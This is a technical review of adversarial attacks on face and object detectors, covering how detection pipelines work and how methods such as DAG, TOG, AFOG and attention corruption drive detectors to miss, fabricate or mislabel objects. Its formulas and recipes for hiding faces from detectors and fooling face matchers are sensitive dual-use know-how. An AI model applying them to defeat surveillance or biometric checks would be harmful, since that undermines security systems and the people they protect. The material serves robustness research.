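# Adversarial robustness of face detection and other multi-stage detection pipelines

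## How a detection pipeline works and what an attacker can aim at

Object detection is the task of finding every object of a given kind in an image and marking where each one is. Face detection is the same task with a single class. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score, and other software usually acts on that list: a tracker follows the boxes from frame to frame, or a face recognition system cuts out each face and compares it with the faces it has on file. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps working when somebody has altered the image, or the scene in front of the camera, in order to make it fail. The attacks in question happen at test time, on a finished system whose training the attacker cannot touch. (Deepfake detectors share the name, but they return one verdict on a whole image or video, which makes them classifiers.)

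A classifier takes one image and returns one label, and an attack on it succeeds when a wrong label's score exceeds the right label's score. A detector returns a number of answers that varies with the image. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the correct output for an image with J objects as J rows of five numbers, four for the box and one for the class. Because J isn't known in advance, the detector scores many candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which describes an early neural detector, lists the many candidates first among the things that make detection harder than classification.

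Having many candidate boxes makes a detector harder to attack. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, point out that a perturbation that fools only some of the candidates may achieve nothing, because the detector can still find the object through the others. They add that with a single candidate box, the problem would reduce to classification.

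### When a box counts as correct

The usual measure of fit between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, it is 0.33. In PASCAL VOC, the benchmark behind the accuracy figures below, a detection is correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5, and a second box on the same object is an error.

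Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Both depend on the score threshold. Suppose a test set contains four faces and a detector returns five boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The third and fifth boxes are wrong. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector reports three boxes, two of them correct, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. At 0.5, it reports four boxes, three of them correct, so precision and recall are both 3/4.

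Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a threshold. We go down the ranked list and record the precision each time a new face is found, which gives 1, 1 and 3/4. The fourth face is never found and contributes zero. AP is the mean over the four faces, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. It depends on the order of the scores, not their values, which is one reason it can mislead under attack. Mean average precision (mAP) usually means the mean of AP over all classes, but Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU thresholds, so two papers' mAP figures may not measure the same thing.

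### Two stages: Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced what became the standard two-stage detector. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still ranks it as a leading choice for high-accuracy work in driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

A convolutional network first turns the image into a coarse grid of features. One step on the grid corresponds to 16 pixels, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels yields a grid of about 60 by 40. Each grid position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each of the roughly 20,000 anchors, a small region proposal network outputs an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold an object of any class) and four numbers that move and resize the anchor to produce a candidate box. For example, the horizontal move is (x − xₐ)/wₐ, where x and xₐ are the horizontal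 centres of the candidate box and the anchor, and wₐ is the anchor's width. The change in width is log(w/wₐ), where w is the candidate box's width.

Most of the first stage's boxes are near-copies of one another, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose intersection over union (IoU) with it exceeds a set limit, then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. It is a fixed rule with no trained weights. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 boxes, and send the 300 with the highest scores to the second stage. In that stage, a pooling step extracts the part of the feature grid under each box and converts it to a fixed size, and a second network assigns a class and refines the box again. A score threshold and a final round of NMS produce the final detections.

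Ren and colleagues also disabled parts of the detector to see what each contributed. With the 100 best-ranked proposals, it reached an mAP of 55.1%. Without the objectness scores, mAP fell to 44.6% with 100 randomly drawn proposals but was 55.8% with 1,000. Losing the ranking therefore did little harm as long as enough proposals got through. The experiment involved no attacker, but it gives a rough idea of the redundancy an attack has to overcome.

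### One stage: SSD and YOLO

Single-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly from the feature grid. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) places four or six default boxes at each position of six grids, with finer grids detecting smaller objects. A 300 by 300 pixel input gives 8,732 boxes, each with a score for every class and four offsets. The detector discards scores below 0.01, applies NMS within each class at an IoU threshold of 0.45, and keeps the 200 highest-scoring detections. That NMS threshold would remove the lower-scoring of two boxes 20 pixels apart in the example above, whereas the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN would keep both.

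A threshold of 0.01 suits a benchmark, where a long ranked list helps AP, but people don't use detectors with a threshold that low. Liu and colleagues drew only the boxes with scores above 0.6 in their example pictures.

The original YOLO detector, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), used far fewer candidates. It divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. The cell that contained an object's centre was responsible for detecting it. Redmon and colleagues trained each box's confidence to equal the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by its IoU with the true box, so a low score can mean that the box is empty or badly placed. With so few boxes, NMS made little difference, adding two to three points of mAP. Some newer detectors have no NMS step for an attacker to target. Nguyen and colleagues give the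 example of DETR, a transformer whose training matches each prediction to at most one object.

### The face cascade: MTCNN

Much of the research on attacking face detectors concerns the multi-task cascaded convolutional network (MTCNN), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (2016). MTCNN runs three networks in sequence, each slower than the one before. In the paper's timings, 300 passes took 0.031 seconds for the first network, P-Net, 0.458 seconds for the second, R-Net, and 1.347 seconds for the third, O-Net. Because O-Net takes more than 40 times as long as P-Net, it makes sense to run it only on what the first two networks have let through.

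P-Net judges windows of 12 by 12 pixels and nothing else. To find larger faces the software shrinks the image repeatedly and runs P-Net on every copy, a stack that goes by the name of image pyramid. The scales follow the rule

sᵢ = (12 / m) × 0.709ⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2, …

where m is the smallest face worth finding, in pixels, and 0.709 is the usual scale factor. *FaceShield* (2024), a method for protecting photographs against deepfakes, relies on this rule to choose which scales to attack.

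P-Net moves its window in steps of 2 pixels, so a 640 by 480 pixel image at full size has (640 − 12)/2 + 1 = 315 window positions across and (480 − 12)/2 + 1 = 235 down, or 74,025 windows in total. Each shrinking step roughly halves the image's area, so the whole pyramid has a little under twice as many.

The step size is 2, although *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2023) gives the same formula with a 4 in its place, which would give only 18,644 windows. Logas's port of MTCNN to the PyTorch library, in *LowKey / align /first_stage.py*, sets the step size to 2, and *Performance analysis of facial recognition* (2021) gives the same value. P-Net's design also implies a step size of 2, because Zhang and colleagues' convolutions move one pixel at a time and the network's single pooling layer moves two.

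Windows that score above 0.6 go through NMS, and the software resizes those that remain to 24 by 24 pixels for R-Net. Boxes that score above 0.7 there go on to O-Net at 48 by 48 pixels. O-Net applies another threshold of 0.7 and also marks five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) describes these thresholds and the factor of 0.709 as widely used in practice. PeekingDuck, an open-source computer vision library, has the same three thresholds as defaults in its *Source code for model.mtcnn*.

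A face gets through the cascade only if all three networks accept it. An attacker can therefore hide a face by making any one network reject it, but must make all three accept a false face to plant one.

### From the box to a name

After detecting a face, a face recognition system uses the landmarks to align it. The software rotates and scales the face until the eyes and mouth sit at standard positions, then crops it and resizes it to the matcher's input size. Detection and these steps make up the front end. The steps after detection resample every pixel, along with any perturbation the attacker has added.

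The matcher is a network f that turns the cropped face into a vector. The system compares this vector with the stored ones, for example through the distance ‖f(a) − f(b)‖, and declares a match if it is close enough to one of them. Training moves the vectors for pictures of the same person closer together and those for different people farther apart, so the matcher can handle people who were not in its training data. The matcher receives only the crop, so it has nothing to compare if the detector misses the face.

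### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe the attacker as searching for a perturbation δ that minimises an adversarial loss on the image x + δ, subject to a size limit d(x + δ, x) < ε. A common choice for d is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 8.

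The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on image x with true label y. The attacker takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

For small changes, the loss grows by about δ · ∇ₓJ, the sum over all pixel values of the change times the gradient. If no change may exceed ε, the sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. The loss then increases by about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, so many tiny changes add up. Bose and Aarabi print the formula with a minus sign, but by their own explanation, that each pixel moves against the direction that would lower the loss, it should be a plus. The minus sign is correct for the targeted version,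 where y is the label the attacker wants the model to output.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step because the linear approximation behind FGSM holds only near the current image. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit.

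Against a detector, the attacker replaces J with a loss over many candidate boxes, such as the sum of their face probabilities. But gradients do not flow through every step of the pipeline. Thresholds and NMS delete boxes. Even in ordinary joint training, the code that Ren and colleagues released treats proposal coordinates as constants, although they also depend on the image. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues found it hard to apply FGSM-like methods to MTCNN as a whole and attacked only P-Net.

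A patch swaps one constraint for another. The attacker may change pixels in a small region as much as they like and must leave the rest alone:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where p is the pattern, M is a mask with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is plainly visible, but an attacker can print it and wear it. Optimising one p over many images at once gives a universal patch.

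All of these methods need the gradient, so they assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the detector's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can send in images and learn from the boxes and scores that come back, or optimise the attack on a known surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Cases in between are common. Bose and Aarabi call their attack "semi-whitebox" because training their perturbation generator requires the detector's weights, but using it on new images does not.

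### What the attacker may want

Each goal acts on a different part of the detector's output.

| Goal | Result | What the attack must change |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | No box on a face or object that is there | The scores of all candidate boxes around it, down |
| Create | A box where there is nothing | The score of at least one candidate box, up |
| Mislabel | A good box with the wrong class | The class scores, while the box survives |
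| Shift the box | A box in the wrong place or of the wrong size | The four position outputs |
| Slow the system down | The right answer too late, or none | The number of boxes that reach NMS |

Nguyen and colleagues have a similar list, except that they class shrunken boxes as vanishing objects. This makes some sense, because the box that sits 50 pixels off its target, at an IoU of 0.33, counts under the usual rule as one missed object and one false alarm, even if its score hasn't dropped. In a face recognition system, that box produces a bad crop. Mislabelling has no real counterpart in a face detector, whose only classes are "face" and "background".

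An attacker can slow the system down by making NMS compare more boxes. If no boxes overlap enough for NMS to delete any, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, or about 38 million for SSD's 8,732 boxes. The score threshold normally removes most boxes before NMS, but an attack can raise the scores of thousands of them above the threshold.

Face recognition adds two goals for an attacker: dodging (avoiding a match with oneself) and impersonation (obtaining a match with someone else). Hiding from the detector may be enough for dodging, but Singh and colleagues consider systems that raise an alarm when the camera picks up no face. Against these systems, the attacker has to stay detectable and fool only the matcher. Impersonation always requires this. A large patch around the eyes gives more control over the matcher but also makes the face harder to detect, so their impersonation attack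 includes a second loss term that raises P-Net's face probability to compensate.

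## Digital experiments with full access: attacking every candidate box of an object detector

To hide an object from a detector, the attacker has to suppress every candidate box around it. If sₙ is the score of the n-th of N candidate boxes on the object and τ is the score threshold, the object disappears only when

max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) < τ

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes it nearly useless to attack only some of an object's boxes. Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes on a dog have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Without an attack, NMS keeps the first and deletes the others. If the attacker lowers the first score to 0.10, NMS keeps the second box instead, and the detector still reports a dog with a confidence of 0.90. A classifier's loss covers a single prediction, so following its gradient lowers one box's score but may not lower the others.

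With a two-stage detector, the attacker also has to deal with candidate boxes that depend on the image. Changing the pixels makes the proposal network produce a new set of boxes, and a perturbation that fools the detector on all the original boxes may not fool it on the new ones.

In the experiments below, the attacker has the detector's weights, sets pixel values directly and computes a separate perturbation for each image.

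### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) addressed both difficulties in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* with a method called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which is still a baseline for newer attacks. DAG treats each candidate box as a small classification problem and attacks all the boxes together.

The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image and collects a set of target boxes. A proposal becomes a target if its IoU with a true object and its score for that object's class both exceed 0.1. Each target tₙ has a true label lₙ. The attacker then randomly shuffles the list of classes so that no class stays in its place, which gives each target a wrong label l′ₙ. Targets of the same class, such as all the dogs in an image, get the same wrong label. "Background" is one of the 21 classes, so the attack occasionally tries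 to make the detector miss an object, but it usually tries to make the detector misclassify it.

Let f(tₙ, c) be the detector's score for class c on box tₙ, before the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. The attacker minimises the sum

L = Σₙ [ f(tₙ, lₙ) − f(tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

which lowers the right label's score and raises the wrong label's score on all the boxes. At each step m, the sum runs only over the active set, meaning the targets that the detector still labels correctly:

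rₘ = Σ over active targets of [ ∇f(tₙ, l′ₙ) − ∇f(tₙ, lₙ) ]

Boxes that already have a wrong label drop out, so the update goes entirely towards the ones that remain. The attacker rescales the result and adds it to the image:

r′ₘ = 0.5 · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞

The pixel value with the largest gradient therefore moves by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the others move in proportion. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they move all pixel values by the same amount. The loop ends when the active set is empty or after 150 steps. It took 41 to 47 steps on average for the two detectors that Xie and colleagues timed, and fewer than 1% of images still had active targets at the limit.

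DAG sets no fixed limit ε on the size of the changes. 150 steps could move one pixel value by 75, but in practice the early stop keeps the changes small. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, every value changes by less than 10.

### One update by hand

In an example with invented numbers, an image has only three pixel values and three candidate boxes on a dog, and the shuffle has produced the wrong label "horse".

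| Box | Dog score | Horse score | Margin (horse − dog) | Gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) |
| B | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | (0.4, 0.6, −0.3) |
| C | 1.2 | 1.8 | +0.6 | (−0.5, 0.2, 0.1) |

The detector already labels box C as a horse, so the active set is A and B. Their gradients add up to (1.0, 0.4, −0.2). Rescaling this sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 gives an update of (0.5, 0.2, −0.1).

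To first order, each margin changes by the dot product of its gradient and the update. For A, the change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25, which takes the margin from −3.0 to −2.75. For B, the change is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.35, which takes the margin from −0.3 to +0.05. Box B is now classified as a horse and leaves the active set.

The update did not use box C's gradient, and C's margin fell by 0.22 to +0.38. If the gradients stayed the same, the next steps would use only A's gradient, and C's margin would drop by about 0.28 each time. After two of these steps the detector would label C as a dog again, so C would return to the active set. The active set shrinks over the run, but not necessarily at every step.

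### Covering boxes that do not exist yet

The loop guarantees wrong labels only on the targets it started with. To also cover the boxes that the proposal network will produce on the altered image, Xie and colleagues used a denser set of targets. While computing the attack, they raised the IoU limit of the proposal network's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000.

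Two 100 by 100 pixel boxes have an IoU of 0.70 when one is shifted horizontally by about 18 pixels, and 0.90 when it is shifted by about 5. With the higher limit, NMS keeps boxes that are much closer together, so any new proposal is likely to lie within a few pixels of one that has already been attacked successfully. Nearby boxes contain nearly the same pixels, so the error tends to spread to them. Xie and colleagues tested this by varying the limit, and the detector's mAP under attack fell as the target set grew.

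They ran the attack on four versions of Faster R-CNN, using the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Each version uses either ZFNet or VGG-16 to compute the feature grid.

| Faster R-CNN version | mAP, clean | mAP under DAG | mAP, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
| VGG-16, trained on VOC 2007 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
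| VGG-16, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

The last column is a control in which Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, keeping the amount of noise but destroying its pattern. mAP fell by less than half a point, so the detectors can cope with unoptimised noise of this strength. More training data didn't help against the attack, as both detectors trained on the larger set had a lower mAP under attack than those trained on the smaller set.

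### Attacking the proposals and their positions

DAG attacks the class scores in the second stage. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the first stage, the region proposal network. If this network passes on no usable boxes, the second stage has nothing to classify. The attacker doesn't need to choose wrong classes, because the proposal network only separates objects from background.

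Their loss has two parts. The label loss is Σⱼ zⱼ log(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j. The switch zⱼ is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.4, and otherwise 0. Minimising it lowers the scores of the good proposals. The shape loss acts on the four numbers that move and resize each anchor:

L_shape = Σⱼ zⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τₓ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ_y)² + (Δwⱼ − τ_w)² + (Δhⱼ − τ_h)² ]

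Here each τ is an offset far larger than any box reaches, 100,000 in the experiments. The large values are there only to make the gradient push all four offsets upwards, which moves the box right and down and makes it bigger. Δx is in units of the anchor's width, so adding 0.5 to it moves a box by half that width, which is enough to turn a perfect box into a miss.

The paper doesn't discuss how the choice of τ affects the balance between the two losses. The derivative of each squared term is about 200,000 times the gradient of an offset, while the derivative of log(sⱼ) is at most 2.5 times the gradient of a score. Li and colleagues add the two losses without weights and then normalise the sum. If the formula matches their code, the shape loss determines nearly the whole direction of the attack. They report no run with only one of the losses, so we can't tell from their results how much the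 label loss contributes.

This reading fits Li and colleagues' report that every run continued to the limit of 210 steps, since the loop should stop early once no good proposals are left. Some proposals with decent scores and a slight overlap must therefore have survived, even though mAP collapsed. On 3,000 images from COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes, the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 fell from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while Gaussian noise reduced it only to 58.7%. Deeper networks held up somewhat better, with ResNet-152 falling from 64.8% to 17.3%.

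The size limit also differed. Li and colleagues required a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, which allows a root-mean-square change of up to about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limits the average change, but individual pixels can change by more.

### A separate loss for each goal

DAG and the proposal attack depend on a proposal network, so neither can compute a perturbation directly on SSD or YOLO. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, avoided this problem by reusing the detector's training loss, which sums objectness, box position and class terms over all the candidate boxes. Their TOG (targeted objectness gradient) attacks run ordinary PGD on some or all of these terms. The choice of terms and sign determines the kind of error the detector makes.

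| Goal | Loss | Direction | YOLOv3 (83.43% clean) | SSD300 (76.11%) | Faster R-CNN (67.37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | All three terms, with the correct detections | Up | 0.56% | 0.86% | 2.64% |
| Vanishing | Objectness, as if the image held no objects | Down | 0.32% | 5.54% | 0.14% |
| Fabrication | Objectness, as if the image held no objects | Up | 0.25% | 0.57% | 1.24% |
| Mislabelling | All three terms, with correct boxes and chosen wrong classes | Down | 3.15% | 2.53% | 2.14% |

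The percentages are mAP on PASCAL VOC after ten steps, with no pixel value changing by more than 8 out of 255. For mislabelling, the chosen class is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability.

Vanishing and fabrication use the same loss with opposite signs. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give for objectness, an image with no objects has a loss of

L_obj = −Σᵢ log(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the objectness probability of candidate box i. Lowering it pushes every Cᵢ towards 0, and raising it pushes every Cᵢ towards 1. If a sigmoid produces Cᵢ from a raw score zᵢ, the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is simply Cᵢ. A box at 0.9 then has nine times the weight of a box at 0.1. For vanishing, this does the job of DAG's active set without any bookkeeping, since boxes that have already fallen hardly affect the gradient. For fabrication, boxes gain weight as they rise, so the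 attack builds on whatever false detections are closest to appearing.

SSD resisted the vanishing attack better than the other detectors, possibly because it uses a background class alongside the object classes instead of a separate objectness output. Chow and colleagues don't discuss this explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than single-stage ones, perhaps because their features draw on a smaller part of the image. The first row of the table is consistent with that result, but in the second row, which uses the vanishing loss, Faster R-CNN had the lowest mAP of the three detectors. Which detector looks most robust therefore depends on the loss the attacker picks.

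All these attacks bring mAP close to zero, so mAP doesn't show whether the detector returned no boxes or many. Chow and colleagues also counted the boxes. Vanishing attacks reduced the number at every score threshold, fabrication attacks multiplied it, and mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged. When the mislabelling attack targeted the least likely class, nearly every object got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the targeted one.

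Chow and colleagues also ran the older methods on the same Faster R-CNN. TOG reduced mAP to 2.64%, DAG to 3.56% and the proposal attack to 4.78%. A method that trains a generator network to produce the perturbations reduced it only to 18.07%, but took a fraction of the time. The attacks did not have equal budgets, which weakens the paper's claim that TOG is the most powerful. DAG took 8 seconds per image against 1.7 for TOG, and it changed the images far less. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, DAG's images scored 0.999 and TOG's 0.862. DAG is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed and can wait a few more seconds per image.

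### Using the boxes to decide where to put the noise

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, also raise the sum of the three loss terms. In spite of the title, their attack does not single out box positions, as the shape loss above does. It uses the predicted boxes as a mask, so that only pixels inside them change:

I′ ← I′ + λ · (∂L/∂I′) · M

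Here I′ is the current image, λ is the step size, and the mask M is the sum of the boxes the detector currently outputs. Once the detector stops detecting an object, the attacker no longer changes that object's pixels unless another box covers them. The loop stops when no boxes remain, or when the distortion or the success rate reaches a preset level.

The attack reduced mAP on COCO from 40.02% to 0.05% for YOLOv8x, the largest model of a 2023 YOLO release, and from 27.90% to 0.10% for Faster R-CNN. These figures count only boxes with confidence above 0.5. Attacking larger YOLOv8 models required more steps and more visible noise.

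In one example image without overlapping objects, the detector reported nothing after 90 attack steps at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.25 it still reported objects, with errors. In another, an orange lay inside the box of a person, and it took about 580 steps before the detector reported nothing at 0.5. Both results are what we would expect from the condition at the start of this section, though two images can't establish a rule. With a lower threshold, the attack has to reduce the scores of more boxes, and reduce them further. Overlapping objects put more boxes on the same pixels.

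### Detection transformers

In DETR and its successors, a backbone network turns the image into a grid of features, called tokens. Encoder layers then update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, where the weights are the model's attention. A decoder uses each of a limited set of learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output and predict one box with a class, or "no object". These detectors have no anchors, no proposal network and usually no NMS.

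This leaves DAG with no dense set of proposals to collect and the proposal attack with no target. A single FGSM step isn't enough to defeat a detection transformer, even though there are fewer boxes to suppress. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found that one step of size 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, only reduced a small DETR's AP on COCO from 42.0% to 32.7%. Ten steps of PGD on the class loss alone reduced it to 7.0%, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 out of 255.

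Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for DETR. Each decoder layer can make its own predictions, and the attack's loss includes the box errors of the intermediate layers as well as the final one. On COCO, the attack beat PGD on two of the four models tested, reaching 3.4% on the largest model. On KITTI, a set of driving images, PGD was stronger on all four.

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested twelve transformers with an attack called AFOG. The "attention" in the title belongs to the attacker. AFOG multiplies the perturbation P by a map A, and updates both by gradient steps:

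x′ = Π[ x + A ⊙ P ]

The map A starts at 1 everywhere and grows where changes do the most damage. Adding it improved results by an average of 15.1% over the same attack without it. When AFOG failed, the map had usually highlighted the wrong region, such as a distant figure instead of the main subject.

The general version of AFOG reduced DETA from 62.9% to 25.6% mAP and AlignDETR from 51.4% to 18.1%. Yahn and colleagues also ran a vanishing version, which uses a loss for an image containing no objects, and it reduced DETA to 3.7% and AlignDETR to 1.6%. The two detectors seemed more robust to the general version because its loss was poorly chosen, not because of the redundant boxes in DETA, a transformer that reintroduces NMS.

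### Attacking the detector's own attention

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, dropped the detection loss altogether. In DETR's encoder, the raw attention scores are

Z = QKᵀ / √d

where Q and K are two sets of vectors computed from the tokens and d is their length. A softmax turns each row of Z into weights that sum to 1. The attacker runs the detector once on the clean image, picks out the tokens inside the detected boxes, and writes down a corrupted version of their rows. PGD then minimises the squared difference between the actual rows and the corrupted ones. The simplest corruption, dispersion, sets every score in the row to 0. All tokens then get equal weight, and each object token receives the same average of the whole image.

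The attack targets the raw scores Z because the softmax blocks the gradient. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own raw score is a(1 − a), which is almost zero when a is near 0 or 1. Targeting the weights left DETR with 7.96% mAP, while targeting the raw scores left it with 0.97%.

Many newer detectors, including the DINO family, use deformable attention, in which each token reads from only a few sampled positions. This defeats older patch attacks that draw every token's attention to a single spot. Alam (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, overcame this with two patches, one of which steers attention towards the other, and reports 0% AP on COCO. Jayasundara and colleagues need no patch, since they can corrupt the few attention weights in the same way as a full row.

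The table shows mAP on COCO. Each attack uses ten steps and the same limit of 8 out of 255. The last six rows are DINO detectors with different backbones.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG, general | AFOG, vanishing | Attention, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
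| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Jayasundara and colleagues call their attack the new state of the art, but they compare it only with the general version of AFOG. On the two DETR models, it is clearly stronger than any earlier attack. On all six DINO detectors, the vanishing version of AFOG had already outperformed dispersion. A different corruption, which reverses the order of the attention scores, beats vanishing AFOG on Swin-L, with 1.44% against 2.4%.

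They also argue that the weakness lies in the attention itself, because four quite different corruptions all wrecked detection on DETR while random noise left it at 39.9%. That doesn't quite follow, because the perturbation is applied to the image and so changes the backbone's features and everything computed from them, not only the attention scores. An attack on those features with the same budget would be a fairer comparison than random noise.

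### How far a white-box result reaches

A white-box attack gives an upper bound on a detector's worst-case accuracy. TOG reduces YOLOv3 to 0.56%, which shows that small perturbations can disable that model. DETA retains 25.6% under attack, but its true worst case may be far lower, and an attack with a better loss may reach it.

The bound also applies only to the exact system that the attacker optimised against. Chow and colleagues took images that DAG had prepared for a Faster R-CNN with 600 by 600 pixel input, resized them, and fed them to a detector with the same weights but 500 by 500 input. The mAP rose from 2.84% to 46.58%, compared with 68.00% on clean images. AFOG took 54 seconds per image to attack EVA on a data-centre GPU, which is too slow to compute a new perturbation for each frame of live video.

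## Digital experiments with full access: face detectors

An attacker can hide a face by making every candidate box on it score as background. An early target was Viola-Jones, the standard face detector until neural networks replaced it.

Like MTCNN, Viola-Jones slides a window over the image and passes each window through a cascade, starting with the simplest classifier. Each classifier adds up the votes of several weak tests, and each test checks whether the difference in brightness between two rectangles is above or below a threshold. A vote changes only when the difference crosses the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

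In 2016, researchers who had designed eyeglass frames to fool face matchers got around this by replacing each hard threshold with a sigmoid σ, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. For one classifier of the cascade, they minimised

Σᵢ [ vᵢ + (uᵢ − vᵢ) · σ(k · (fᵢ(x + r) − bᵢ)) ] − T + c · |r|

Here r is the perturbation, fᵢ is the brightness difference in test i, and bᵢ is its threshold. The test adds uᵢ to the total if fᵢ is above the threshold and vᵢ if it is below, and the classifier needs a total of T to accept the window. The constant c penalises large changes. A large k makes the sigmoid resemble the real test but shrinks the gradient away from the threshold, so the researchers had to search for a suitable k. If a brightness difference is 2 units below its threshold, the slope is about 0.1 at k = 1 and 0.00000002 at k = 10.

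They attacked only the first classifier, since one rejection is enough for the detector to miss a face, and changed only pixels on the face. The full detector then missed 19 of 20 frontal faces. The average change per pixel, summed over the three colour channels, was 16, which they considered noticeable. When they first added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig or a winter hat, the detector missed all 20 faces and the average change fell to 3. That figure excludes the changes made by adding the wig and the hat, so it understates how different the pictures look.

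McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, did the opposite and planted faces, without using a gradient. They first tried blending a photograph of a face with a cover image, such as granite. This failed because Viola-Jones stopped detecting the face at 16% granite, while people could still see it at up to 58%. They then repeatedly moved a random pixel in the photograph halfway towards the cover image, undoing the change if Viola-Jones no longer found the face. Viola-Jones still detected faces in the resulting images, but McCoyd and Wagner, who were the only judges, didn't think they looked like faces. They also adapted the method to images shown to a camera.

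### A network that generates the perturbation

Bose and Aarabi trained a Faster R-CNN to detect faces and then trained a second network, the generator G, to fool it. They begin with a constrained problem: find the smallest change to the image x such that the detector labels every proposal as background. The constraint is hard to handle because it contains a whole neural network, so they replace it with a penalty for each proposal that still looks like a face:

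L_G = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σₙ max(0, Z_face(n) − Z_background(n))

where x′ = x + G(x) is the altered image and the Z values are the detector's raw scores for proposal n. A proposal with a face score of 3 and a background score of 1 adds 2λ to the loss. Once the background score is higher, the proposal adds nothing and has no effect on the gradient, much as boxes drop out of the active set in Dense Adversary Generation.

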